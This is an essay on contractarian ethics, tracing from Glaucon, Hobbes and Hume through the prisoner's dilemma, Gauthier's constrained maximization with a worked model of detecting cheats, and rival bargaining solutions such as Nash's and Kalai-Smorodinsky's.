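# Morality by agreement: whether competing agents would converge on moral norms, and what becomes of those who cannot bargain

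## The idea that morality is a bargain

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms are the rules that rational, self-interested parties would agree to for their own benefit. On this view, the norm against theft holds because each person does better where nobody steals than where everybody does, and so has a reason not to steal provided the others don't either. Contractarians doubt that anyone can ground morality in the will of a god or an ideal of human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, and they try not to assume that people already care about one another. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the view its classic form in the seventeenth century. Its most complete modern version comes from David Gauthier, who argued in 1986 that it is in people's interest to become disposed to keep fair agreements.

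If the view is right, agents (anything that has aims and chooses actions to serve them) might start with no moral motive, compete with each other, and still end up with moral norms, simply because each is clever enough to see what benefits it.

### Glaucon, Hobbes and Hume

The first famous statement of this idea is in Plato's *Republic*, where the young Athenian Glaucon sets out what "they say" about the origin of justice because he wants to hear it refuted. On this account, doing wrong benefits the doer, but the harm to the victim is greater than the gain. People who have both done and suffered wrong, and who lack the power to do it without suffering it, decide they are better off agreeing not to wrong one another. They write the agreement into law and call whatever the law commands just. Justice is then a compromise between the best life, which is to do wrong without being punished, and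 the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no means of revenge.

Glaucon concludes that a man strong enough to wrong others safely would never join the compact, since "he would be mad" to do so, and that those who do join keep to it only because they have to. To support the second claim, he tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave the same way.

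The strong man and the man with the ring pose separate problems, and much of the later literature deals with only one of them. The man with the ring gains from the agreement and gains still more by breaking it in secret, so a contractarian has to show that cheating is likely to leave him worse off. The strong man never made an agreement, so arguments about the consequences of getting caught breaking one don't apply to him.

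Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. People differ in strength and wit, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. The result is war, which for Hobbes includes a standing readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself. Everyone in this condition has a right to everything, even to another person's body. It is therefore rational for each person to lay down that right, so long as others do the same. But someone has to go first, and whoever keeps his side of a deal before the other has done so "does but betray himself to his enemy", since words alone are too weak to hold the other to it. Hobbes concludes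 that valid agreements need a state to punish those who break them.

Later in the book, the Foole (Hobbes's spelling) raises the same challenge as the man with the ring. He admits that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, above all when the prize, such as a kingdom, would put the winner beyond anyone's power to hurt him. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes first narrows the question to cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power exists to enforce the deal. He then argues that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a gamble that happened to succeed was still foolish. He also argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenants, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, can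 join or stay in an alliance only through his allies' mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their continuing to make it.

Hobbes's argument is good against open treachery. It is weaker against a person who cheats once, quietly, for a moderate gain and at good odds, because that person does not declare that he is willing to cheat. Whether he can count on the mistakes of others depends on how well they detect cheats, a question of fact to which Hobbes only asserts an answer. The Scottish philosopher David Hume seems to have been less confident. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume at first held that injustice is always against a person's long-term interest, but in his later work did not answer the "sensible knave" who expects to profit from a breach too small to damage society.

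Hume's larger contribution was to ask when rules of justice, by which he means chiefly rules about property and promises, are useful. In *Of Justice*, he changes the conditions of life one at a time and looks at what happens to the rules. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantity, nobody would bother to mark off property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. If goods stayed scarce but everyone cared for others as much as for himself, nobody would need to bind a neighbour with a promise. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it, and a decent man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with the first sword he finds. Hume concludes that justice is useful only between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the benefits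 of fair dealing.

Hume adds that society "supposes a degree of equality" in power, and he accepts that rational creatures too weak to resist us would have a claim on our kindness but none on our justice. Following John Rawls, philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice: moderate scarcity, limited generosity and, in Hume's version, a rough equality of power. Hobbes took this equality to be a plain fact about human bodies, but Hume treats it as a condition that may not hold, which brings back the problem of the man strong enough not to need a bargain.

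### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models the problem Hobbes saw with a puzzle called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

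To stay silent is to "cooperate" with one's partner and to confess is to "defect". With the points that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses, where more is better, the game looks like this (the row player's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, and since the other player can reason the same way, both end with 1 point when they could have had 3. The table closely fits the older arguments. Glaucon's best life is the 5, his worst is the 0, and his compact is the 3, while Hobbes's war is the 1. The man who keeps his word first in the state of nature risks the 0, whereas the Foole, whose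 partner has already kept his word, chooses between 3 and 5.

A few terms make it possible to state the contractarian argument exactly.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Where everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right risks a crash, so driving on the left is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is stable because a player who switches to cooperating alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0.

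The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If two fishermen each catch 4 fish a day working alone, their disagreement point is 4 and 4.

The *cooperative surplus* is what the parties gain together beyond that. If the same two fishermen catch 14 fish with a shared net, the surplus is 6, because they would have had 8 anyway.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If Bill has a blue cap and prefers red, and Rose has a red cap and prefers blue, swapping caps leaves both better off. In the table, the move from 1 and 1 to 3 and 3 is a Pareto improvement. The move from 5 and 0 to 3 and 3 is not, even if it looks fair, because the defector loses 2 points.

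In these terms, contractarians say that moral rules move people from a bad disagreement point to a Pareto improvement that they could not reach by choosing separately. But the better outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as it stands. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued against Hobbes that if rational people defect before signing a contract because they gain by defecting, they will defect afterward for the same reason. The contract therefore works only if something else changes too. Hobbes changes the payoffs. If a sovereign takes 3 points from anyone who defects, the payoffs for defecting fall from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2, and cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. But people must first cooperate to set up the sovereign, which raises Hampton's problem again. Others have the same players meet repeatedly or, like Gauthier, change the players' dispositions.

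### What the bargain is supposed to do

Contractarianism is easily confused with contractualism, whose proponents include Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists also explain morality through agreement, but they hold that moral norms are those one can justify to each person, and they treat the wish to justify oneself as a moral motive from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* locates the difference in that wish. A contractarian may also want to justify his conduct to others, but only because doing so gets them to act in ways that serve him, so he has no such reason to justify himself to someone whose cooperation he does not need. A contractualist has a reason to justify himself even to that person. Evidence that selfish agents learn to cooperate therefore supports contractarianism but has little bearing on contractualism, which does not start from selfishness.

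Contractarianism is also a form of constructivism, the view that a norm is correct because a specified procedure would produce it. PhilPapers' *moral constructivism* contrasts this with moral realism, on which moral truths correspond to an independent order of facts. Suppose the fishermen agree that the owner of the net will take 8 fish and his partner 6. A realist can say that a fair division existed before they talked and that they may have missed it. A constructivist holds that if the bargain met the right conditions, the division is fair because they would agree to it, and there is no separate standard of fairness that they could have missed.

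A great deal then depends on "the right conditions". *Contractual Constructions* divides the procedure into a starting position, the parties' reasoning and the content of their agreement. In a theory of this kind, the starting position and the reasoning have to determine the content. If the theorist places no limits on the starting position, the stronger party can use threats to get a better deal, and the result is what Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage". If the theorist rules out threats because they are wrong, the theory assumes a moral norm before the bargain that was supposed to produce all of them. Contractarians reply that fair terms are good strategy, since people do not reliably keep agreements forced on them. That may be true between parties who can make trouble later, but it is hard to see how it helps anyone who cannot.

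Critics also question whether anybody ever made the agreement. Hume objected that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, and Ronald Dworkin objected much later that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Most contractarians answer that the contract is a thought experiment for discovering what reason requires. But the claim that competing agents converge on morality is a prediction about what agents will actually do, so proofs, simulations, experiments and history can all count for or against it.

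### Three claims about convergence

The prediction runs together three claims that can come apart.

The most modest claim is that competing agents come to keep some cooperative rules. A rule passes the test in Sugden's reconstruction of Hume if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, prefers to follow it so long as the others do, and is better off than with no rule at all. Driving on the left passes, but cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma fails because each player would still prefer to defect.

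Agents who all benefit from having rules may not arrive at the same rules, just as some countries drive on the right and others on the left. Two fishermen who gain a surplus of 6 by cooperating could split it evenly or 5 to 1, and either split leaves both better off than fishing alone. If one of them can burn the other's boat, the disagreement point, which is what each gets without a deal, shifts in his favour, and he can hold out for more. Two communities of equally rational agents might therefore keep quite different rules because they began with different distributions of power or settled early on different habits. Someone who hopes that intelligence by itself leads to one morality needs a reason to think that these differences would disappear.

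The most demanding claim is that the rules count as morality. One doubt is about motive. Nicholas Southwood objects that a person with only contractarian reasons would have no cause for guilt after wronging someone, and could at most be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally. On Sugden's reading, Hume also thought self-interest was not enough. He held that it first establishes the rules of justice, but that people come to regard them as moral through sympathy with those who would be hurt if the rules were broken. If that is right, agents without sympathy could follow all the same rules without having a morality.

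The rest of the doubt concerns outsiders. Hume describes a family adopting rules for its own members only, several families then joining under common rules, and separate societies extending the rules to one another once they find the contact useful. At each stage the rules have no force beyond the group that benefits from them. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had kept such an agreement, often unspoken, among themselves in order to dominate everyone else. Such an agreement could meet every condition for a cooperative rule among its members. Contractarians can reply that it was irrational to exclude people who had so much to contribute, and that a better bargain would have included them. That reply depends on what the excluded had to contribute, so it does not protect a being that can neither add to the surplus nor punish those who ignore it.

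## Gauthier's argument that it pays to keep agreements

Hobbes's answer to the Foole depends on how well people can spot a cheat, but he gives no way to tell how well they must do it for his answer to hold. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier provides a way in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as part of his argument that keeping fair agreements benefits those who keep them. His aim is more ambitious than Rawls's. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier explains that Rawls uses the theory of rational choice as a tool for working out a theory of justice, whereas Gauthier wants to develop moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice.

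### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

Gauthier starts from the account of rationality that economists use, in which a rational person chooses the option that best satisfies their preferences, whatever those preferences are. An outcome's "utility" measures how well it satisfies them. He also assumes that people take no interest in each other's welfare. He doesn't claim that people are really like this, but he thinks people should have reason to be moral even if they were.

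Such people don't always need morality. *Irrelevance and Evaluation* (Svejda 2010) explains that Gauthier calls a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone" because each person can pursue his own gain there without limit and everyone still benefits. But in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, two people who each choose the act that earns them more points end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Gauthier concludes that the rule "always maximize your own utility" is self-defeating. In Darwall's summary, others will often refuse to make agreements with people who live by that rule, so they are likely to end up with less utility than people who live by a rule of keeping mutually beneficial agreements.

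Gauthier therefore asks which way of choosing a rational person would adopt. A *straightforward maximizer* takes the option that best serves her aims at each choice. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a joint plan if everyone does better under it than they would by acting separately, if its terms are close to fair, and if she expects to gain given what the others are likely to do. Because of the last condition, she defects if she can see that the other party is going to cheat. Gauthier defines fair terms with a bargaining formula called minimax relative concession, and his Lockean proviso bars people from bringing to the bargain gains they made by worsening someone else's situation.

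Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps her side of a deal even when the other party has already delivered, nobody will find out, and the two will never meet again. A shopkeeper who gives the right change so that customers will come back is still a straightforward maximizer, because he is acting for his own long-term gain.

To show why an egoist would want to be a constrained maximizer, Gauthier first supposes that people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as setting two arguments about this case against each other. According to one, the straightforward maximizer does better because she can match whatever a constrained maximizer gets and can also cheat when it benefits her. Gauthier rejects this argument because it treats other people's behaviour as fixed. If people are transparent,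 others can see that she would cheat, so they defect and she gets 1 point from everyone she meets. Constrained maximizers get 3 from each other and 1 from her. With full transparency, being a constrained maximizer therefore never leaves a person worse off and often leaves her better off.

Real people are harder to read. If they were completely opaque, a constrained maximizer would have to guess whom to trust, and cheats would do well. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. His argument then depends on how accurately people can read each other.

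### How well people must read one another

Let cheating a cooperator be worth 1 and trusting a cheat be worth 0. Joint cooperation is worth *c* to each party and joint defection *n*, where *c* is larger than *n* and both lie between 0 and 1. Three more quantities describe the population:

- *r* is the share of people who are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
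- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained maximizer fools her and cheats her.

In every other case both parties defect and get *n*. A constrained maximizer therefore starts from *n*, gains *c* − *n* when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses *n* when a cheat fools her. A straightforward maximizer also starts from *n*, and gains 1 − *n* whenever he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her. On average they get:

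Constrained: *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

Straightforward: *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

The first is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/(*r*(*c* − *n*))

The first term on the right is the ratio of a successful cheat's gain to the gain of each member of an honest pair. The second reflects what honest people lose by falling for cheats, and it grows as honest people become rarer. With *c* = 2/3, *n* = 1/3 and half the population honest, the terms are 2 and 1, so honest pairs must succeed more than three times as often as cheats do.

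For these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*, which makes the effect of changes in the population easy to see. The last column gives the success rate at which cheats would do as well as honest people, if honest pairs recognise each other nine times in ten.

| Constrained maximizers in the population | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* when *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.01 | 0.45 |
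| 90% | 2.11 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.009 |

How well cheats deceive matters as much as how many people are constrained. In the row where half the population is constrained, if cheats succeed 20% of the time, constrained maximizers average 0.45 and straightforward maximizers 0.40. If cheats succeed 30% of the time, both average 0.43. At 40% the cheats are ahead, by 0.47 to 0.42, although nobody's payoffs or values have changed. Even where almost everyone is honest, a cheat does as well as an honest person if he succeeds about half as often as honest pairs manage to cooperate.

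Gauthier's argument does not show that cleverer agents will be more moral. Cleverness helps people both to read others and to fool them, and the result depends on the ratio between the two. Agents that can read each other's program code would be closer to Gauthier's transparent case than people are. The threshold for this ratio also depends on the size of the surplus. If joint cooperation is worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, the threshold in a half-honest population doubles from 3 to 6.

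The table also casts doubt on the idea that morality could start from nothing. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constraint is the better strategy only once about 29% of the population is constrained. People who copy whoever is doing best will abandon honesty below that share and adopt it above. So the argument explains why a fairly honest society stays honest better than it explains how a society of egoists becomes honest. The exception is a population in which nobody ever falls for a cheat, because constrained maximizers then lose nothing by waiting for honest partners.

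### Choosing a disposition while others choose theirs

Gauthier's comparison takes the mix of people as given. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that it therefore fits only a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow their rules. Two rational actors who are both deciding what kind of person to be have to think about each other's decision. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2 again, their average payoffs look like this (the row player's come first):

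| | Other becomes constrained | Other becomes straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Become constrained** | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| **Become straightforward** | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

This is a better game to be in than the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to become constrained or to stay straightforward. There are therefore two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which both are constrained, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

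Gauthier had proposed a principle for games of roughly this kind in a 1975 paper called "Coordination". He held that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, each player should do their part in it. If they followed this principle, both players would choose constraint. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, doubts that someone who only asks what is best for himself can reach this principle. He imagines two footballers on the same team who have no time to talk. One is about to pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right to meet the ball. If both go left they have a 10% chance of scoring, if both go right they have an 11% chance, and otherwise they have none. Obviously they should go right. But each has a reason to go right only if the other will.

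The players get out of this circle by asking "What should we do?" Sugden argues that this is a different kind of reasoning from asking "What should I do, given what you will do?" He thinks constrained maximization is best understood as a version of this "team reasoning", which is a larger concession than it may seem.

If Sugden is right, the agents who reach cooperation are no longer quite the separate maximizers Gauthier began with. Their choice is also riskier than the footballers', because when the two dispositions don't match, the constrained player gets 0.27 and the straightforward one 0.47. A player who is unsure of the other's disposition therefore has a reason to stay straightforward.

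Franssen adds that honest people can exploit each other by accident, which the simple formula leaves out. If each of two constrained maximizers independently recognises the other nine times in ten, both succeed in only 81 meetings out of 100. In another 18, one cooperates while the other defects, mistaking her for a cheat.

By Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximizer cooperates even with someone who would cooperate no matter what. But the reason for becoming constrained was that cheats lose partners, and an unconditional cooperator would not leave. An egoist would therefore seem to do better with a third disposition, which is to keep agreements only with those who would otherwise refuse to deal with him and exploit the rest. The philosopher Peter Danielson later tested rules of this kind against each other in computer simulations.

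### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose constraint does have the higher expected utility, and a woman has become a constrained maximizer. Her partner has recognised this and already delivered his side of the deal. She could now break the deal and get 1 instead of *c*, with no consequences. Gauthier thinks this would be irrational, because he counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to have.

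The British philosopher Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but the things he does under its influence are still irrational. Gauthier accepted some hard conclusions of his own view. MacIntosh (1989) notes in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier defended nuclear retaliation as rational if the intention to retaliate had been rational to form, even though the threat has already failed to deter by the time anyone retaliates.

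The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a sillier example that isolates the same step. An eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to rip out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate shouts the word. Pressing the button was rational, but Carlsmith leans towards thinking that ripping out your hair is not.

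He also points out that the eccentric paid only for the pressing. Gauthier's agents differ because their partners cooperate based on a prediction of what the agents will do later. A woman who would drop her disposition at the first safe opportunity would not have convinced a good judge of character. The Eureka case therefore refutes the general principle that one should act on any disposition it was rational to acquire, but not a narrower principle about dispositions that work by letting others predict what we will do.

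MacIntosh's objection applies to the narrower principle as well. The need to be predictable explains why she would want her disposition to be permanent, but not why acting on it is rational once it has served its purpose. By the same test that made it rational to acquire the disposition, it would now be rational to get rid of it if she could. If she can't, then something like a habit or a compulsion is making her cooperate, and it is hard to call her act voluntary or rational. Or she may have come to prefer keeping agreements with people who do the same. Then she acts rationally and freely, but nothing is constraining her, because she is doing what she now wants most. MacIntosh thinks this second reading fits the book better overall, although Gauthier insists in places that constraint is more than a new set of preferences.

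Which reading is right may not matter much for predicting what competing agents will do, because a population with strong habits of honesty and one that likes being honest will both keep their agreements. But the objection does show that the argument fails for an agent that can change its own dispositions quickly and in private. Its partners have no reason to trust the disposition they see now, since it may be gone by the time they have done their part.

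The agreements discussed so far were ones that people actually made, but on Gauthier's view morality consists of terms that rational people *would* have agreed to in a bargaining session that never took place. Carlsmith changes his story to show why this needs a further argument. Suppose you foolishly turned down the ten million dollars and never pressed the button. Becoming a hair-ripper would have been rational, but that gives you no reason to rip out your hair now. For almost any behaviour, someone could have made you an offer worth accepting, so a contractarian has to explain why the imaginary bargain over morality binds you when the others don't.

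Gauthier replied in 2013 that, since we cannot hold the bargaining session, living by its results brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. This appeals to people who value voluntary association, but the egoist he set out to persuade may not be one of them. Svejda similarly objects that a person who bargains without any of the moral and social ideas we grew up with would be a stranger to us, so it is unclear why her choices should matter to us. A more modest defence is that people who can recognise each other as willing to follow roughly fair terms spare themselves haggling and fighting. This gives each of them a reason to follow the terms that others around them already follow, but much less reason to follow ideal terms that nobody keeps.

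### Hampton, Binmore and Moehler

Hampton objects to Hobbes that people who defect before a contract will defect after it. This is one half of a dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other half is that passions such as greed and fear may make people fight in the state of nature, and people will still be greedy and afraid after they sign. Gauthier faces a version of this dilemma, because his argument works only if whatever kept people from cooperating before the agreement stops doing so afterwards.

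Gauthier answers that people can retrain themselves, so that when the time comes to keep an agreement they no longer reason as they did when they needed it. If one accepts the step from disposition to act, this deals with the reasoning that leads people to defect. It does less for the passions, since following an argument about expected utility does not stop someone from being frightened. Hampton thought that people who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation would probably not manage to motivate themselves, and that they would already need some natural inclination towards morality. Gauthier expects upbringing to teach people to feel guilty when they cheat, but he deliberately leaves such feelings out of his argument.

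The economist Ken Binmore charged that Gauthier had changed the game instead of solving it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses once and cannot affect the other's choice. If players can first adopt visible dispositions and then respond to each other's, they are playing a game with an extra stage, and cooperation there does not show that cooperation is rational in the original game. Some critics go further and call Gauthier's position contradictory. They hold that payoffs just record what a player would choose, so a player who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

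Sugden has a good answer to the charge of contradiction. One can take payoffs to measure what a player would prefer in decisions that involve nobody else, and then it remains an open question what the player should do in a game. The milder charge still seems right to me-

 and Gauthier could accept it without much loss. Whether people live in the larger game is a question of fact about how well they can commit themselves and read each other. MacIntosh's preferred reading also changes the game, though in a different way: if constrained maximizers want to keep faith, their payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma.

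The philosopher Michael Moehler objects that constrained maximization moralizes rationality. Someone who thinks it rational to pass up the most beneficial option because others are doing the same is already reasoning in a partly moral way, so Gauthier's account of rationality assumes some of the morality he meant to derive from it. Moehler later calls it a misconception that contractarians must derive morality from orthodox rational choice theory alone, and he agrees that such a project would deserve many doubts. This reply may defend contractarianism as a moral theory, which can reasonably start from modest moral premises, but it doesn't support the claim that agents with no such premises will arrive at morality by competing.

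### Gauthier's revision of 2013

Gauthier gave up several parts of the theory in the years after the book, and in "Twenty-Five On" (2013) he replaced its central idea. Instead of describing cooperators as maximizers who hold themselves back, he describes rational agents as Pareto-optimizers. They look for an outcome in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and they do their part to bring it about. He also no longer treats grounding morality in reason as a bargaining problem. These revisions change what it means for self-interested people to act rationally, without giving them any new concern for others.

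In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier compares two simple and similar interactions. When people each make their best reply to the others, they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome in one interaction, as if led by Adam Smith's invisible hand, but not in the other. He argues that we should judge rational interaction by whether it reaches such an outcome, and that a social contract has to coordinate people's choices where the invisible hand is missing. *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him calling the orthodox theory "mistaken" and saying that a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace it.

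Pareto-optimality alone doesn't determine which outcome to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome where both cooperate is Pareto-optimal, but so are the two outcomes where one player cheats the other, because the cheat would lose by any change. Gauthier therefore adds a principle he calls maximin proportionate gain. For each person, it takes the gain from cooperation as a proportion of the most that person could have gained, and it selects the outcome where the smallest proportion is as large as possible. The two fishermen who catch 4 fish each alone and 14 together could each gain at most 6. If they take 7 each, both get half of their possible gain. If they split the catch 8 to 6, one gets two thirds and the other only one third, so the principle selects the even split.

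The revision removes the awkward step from disposition to act, since a Pareto-optimizer has a single standard for both. But it gives up a strength of the 1986 argument, in which Gauthier told a person who accepted only ordinary maximization that he would lose by his own standard if he remained a cheat among people who could recognize his disposition. Gauthier now asks this person to adopt a different standard because everyone does better when everyone adopts it. The egoist in the prisoner's dilemma already knew that, and wanted to know why he should cooperate when he could do still better by letting the others adopt the standard without him.

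## The terms that self-interested bargainers would reach

A constrained maximizer keeps agreements whose terms are close to fair, so Gauthier also has to say which terms are fair. If reason alone could determine one way to split a surplus, such as the fishermen's 6 fish, rational people could work out the terms of morality without meeting. Since 1950, economists and philosophers have proposed several formulas for dividing a surplus, and these give different results.

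### Nash's solution

The American mathematician John Nash reduced a bargain to two things: the outcomes that the parties could agree on, and the disagreement point. He measured each outcome by its utility to each party, and then set out four conditions, or axioms, that a rational bargain should meet:

- *Efficiency*: the parties don't pass up a Pareto improvement.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
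- *Scale invariance*: the result doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures a party's utility, because utility has no natural unit.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Take what each party gains over the disagreement point, multiply the two gains, and choose the agreement with the largest product. If an agreement is worth *x* and *y* to the parties, and they get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without one, they maximize

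(*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂)

If two people are dividing 100 points and get nothing unless they agree, the product of their shares is 50 × 50 = 2,500 for an even split, 2,400 for a 60–40 split, and 900 for a 90–10 split.

Selfish people don't care about maximizing the product of their gains, but a certain kind of haggling leads them to terms that do so. The economist Frederik Zeuthen described this process in 1930, and John Harsanyi later showed that it ends at Nash's solution. Each side divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer instead of getting its own by what it would lose if the talks broke down. The side with the lower ratio has less reason to hold out, so it makes the next concession.

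Gauthier applies Zeuthen's idea to the story of Sam McGee, a prospector who has found the richest vein of gold in the Yukon but lacks the $100 he needs to register his claim. Only a banker called Grasp can lend it to him. Suppose McGee offers Grasp 20% of the claim and Grasp demands 60%. If McGee gave in, his share would fall from 80% to 40%, so he would lose half of what he would lose if the deal collapsed. If Grasp gave in, his share would fall from 60% to 20%, so he would lose two thirds of what he would lose without a deal. McGee's proportional loss is smaller, so he concedes first, and the two keep making concessions until each has half. The split would be the same even if McGee had spent years searching for the gold.

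An equal split in Nash's sense need not be an equal split of money. Suppose the 100 points are pounds, and the second party is so poor that his first few pounds matter far more to him than later ones. If his utility is the square root of the money he gets, while the first party values every pound equally, Nash's rule gives the first party £67 and the poor man £33. The two are equally rational, but the poor man accepts less because he has more to fear from losing the deal.

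### Kalai, Smorodinsky and Gauthier

In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. This rule often gives the same result as Nash's, but the two differ if, for example, two people divide 100 fish, neither gets any without a deal, and the second can use at most 50 before the rest spoil.

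Under Nash's rule they still take 50 each, because the limit only removes splits they would not have chosen, and by the independence axiom this does not change the outcome. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule the split changes, because the most the second person could get has fallen from 100 to 50. Each now gets two thirds of their best possible result, about 67 for the first person and 33 for the second.

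Each answer has some merit. A 50–50 split gives the second person everything he could use, but gives the first only half of what she could. Yet it's odd for him to give up 17 fish because he couldn't have used a larger share that nobody was going to offer him.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace the independence axiom with monotonicity, the condition that a party whose options improve should not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two partners can choose a project worth 75 to each of them, a project worth 100 to either one and nothing to the other, or a lottery between such projects. Nash's rule selects 75 each. Then a project worth 100 to the first partner and 70 to the second becomes available. The product of their gains would rise from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's rule selects the new project. The second partner loses 5, even though for any amount the first might receive, the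 second could now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would instead give each partner about 77.

Gauthier's own principle in *Morals by Agreement* is minimax relative concession. He imagines each party first claiming the most it could get from the deal and then backing down. A party's relative concession is the part of its possible gain that it gives up:

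relative concession = (best possible − proposed) / (best possible − disagreement)

Gauthier argues that rational bargainers choose the outcome where the largest relative concession, meaning the share of one's possible gain that one gives up, is as small as possible. If the people with the fish settle on 50–50, the first concedes a half and the second nothing. At 67–33 both concede a third, and any other split would make one of them concede more. For two parties, Gauthier's rule always gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, since conceding a third of one's possible gain is the same as keeping two thirds of it.

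Gauthier defends his principle with Zeuthen's account of bargaining, but he measures each concession from the party's opening claim. If the parties compare their latest offers instead, as in Zeuthen's version, they reach a different agreement. Suppose the first person proposes a 67–33 split in their own favour and the second proposes 50–50. The first would lose 17 out of 67, about a quarter, by accepting the other's offer, while the second would lose 17 out of 50, about a third. The first has the smaller proportional loss and so must concede, which moves them towards Nash's solution.

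In 1993 Gauthier gave up minimax relative concession and endorsed the Nash solution. In 2013 he revised his view again and proposed maximin proportionate gain, which is mathematically equivalent to his original proposal because maximizing the smallest proportionate gain also minimizes the largest relative concession. Gauthier worked on the question longer than anyone and changed his mind twice, so it is hard to believe that every rational bargainer would find the same answer obvious.

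The Yale economist Barry Nalebuff (2019) shows a further ambiguity in Nash's axioms, which lead to one result if the parties think in terms of gains over having no deal and to another if they think in terms of sacrifices from their ideal. He finds that any solution that is the same both ways must lie between two limits. At one limit, the parties maximize the sum of their gains, each measured as a fraction of that party's best possible gain. At the other, they make those fractions equal. For the 100 fish, the first limit is 50–50 and the second is 67–33, so this extra test does not rule out any split between the answers already in dispute.

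### What each side can fall back on

The choice of formula often matters less than the disagreement point. If the first party would have 40 without a deal and the second would have nothing, the surplus is only 60. Both rules give each party half of that surplus, so the final split is 70–30.

| Two parties divide 100 | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has anything to fall back on | 50–50 | 50–50 |
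| The second can use at most 50 | 50–50 | 67–33 |
| The second's utility is the square root of his share | 67–33 | 62–38 |
| The first can fall back on 40 | 70–30 | 70–30 |

Each formula gives the same result whether the first party earned the 40 or took it by force the day before.

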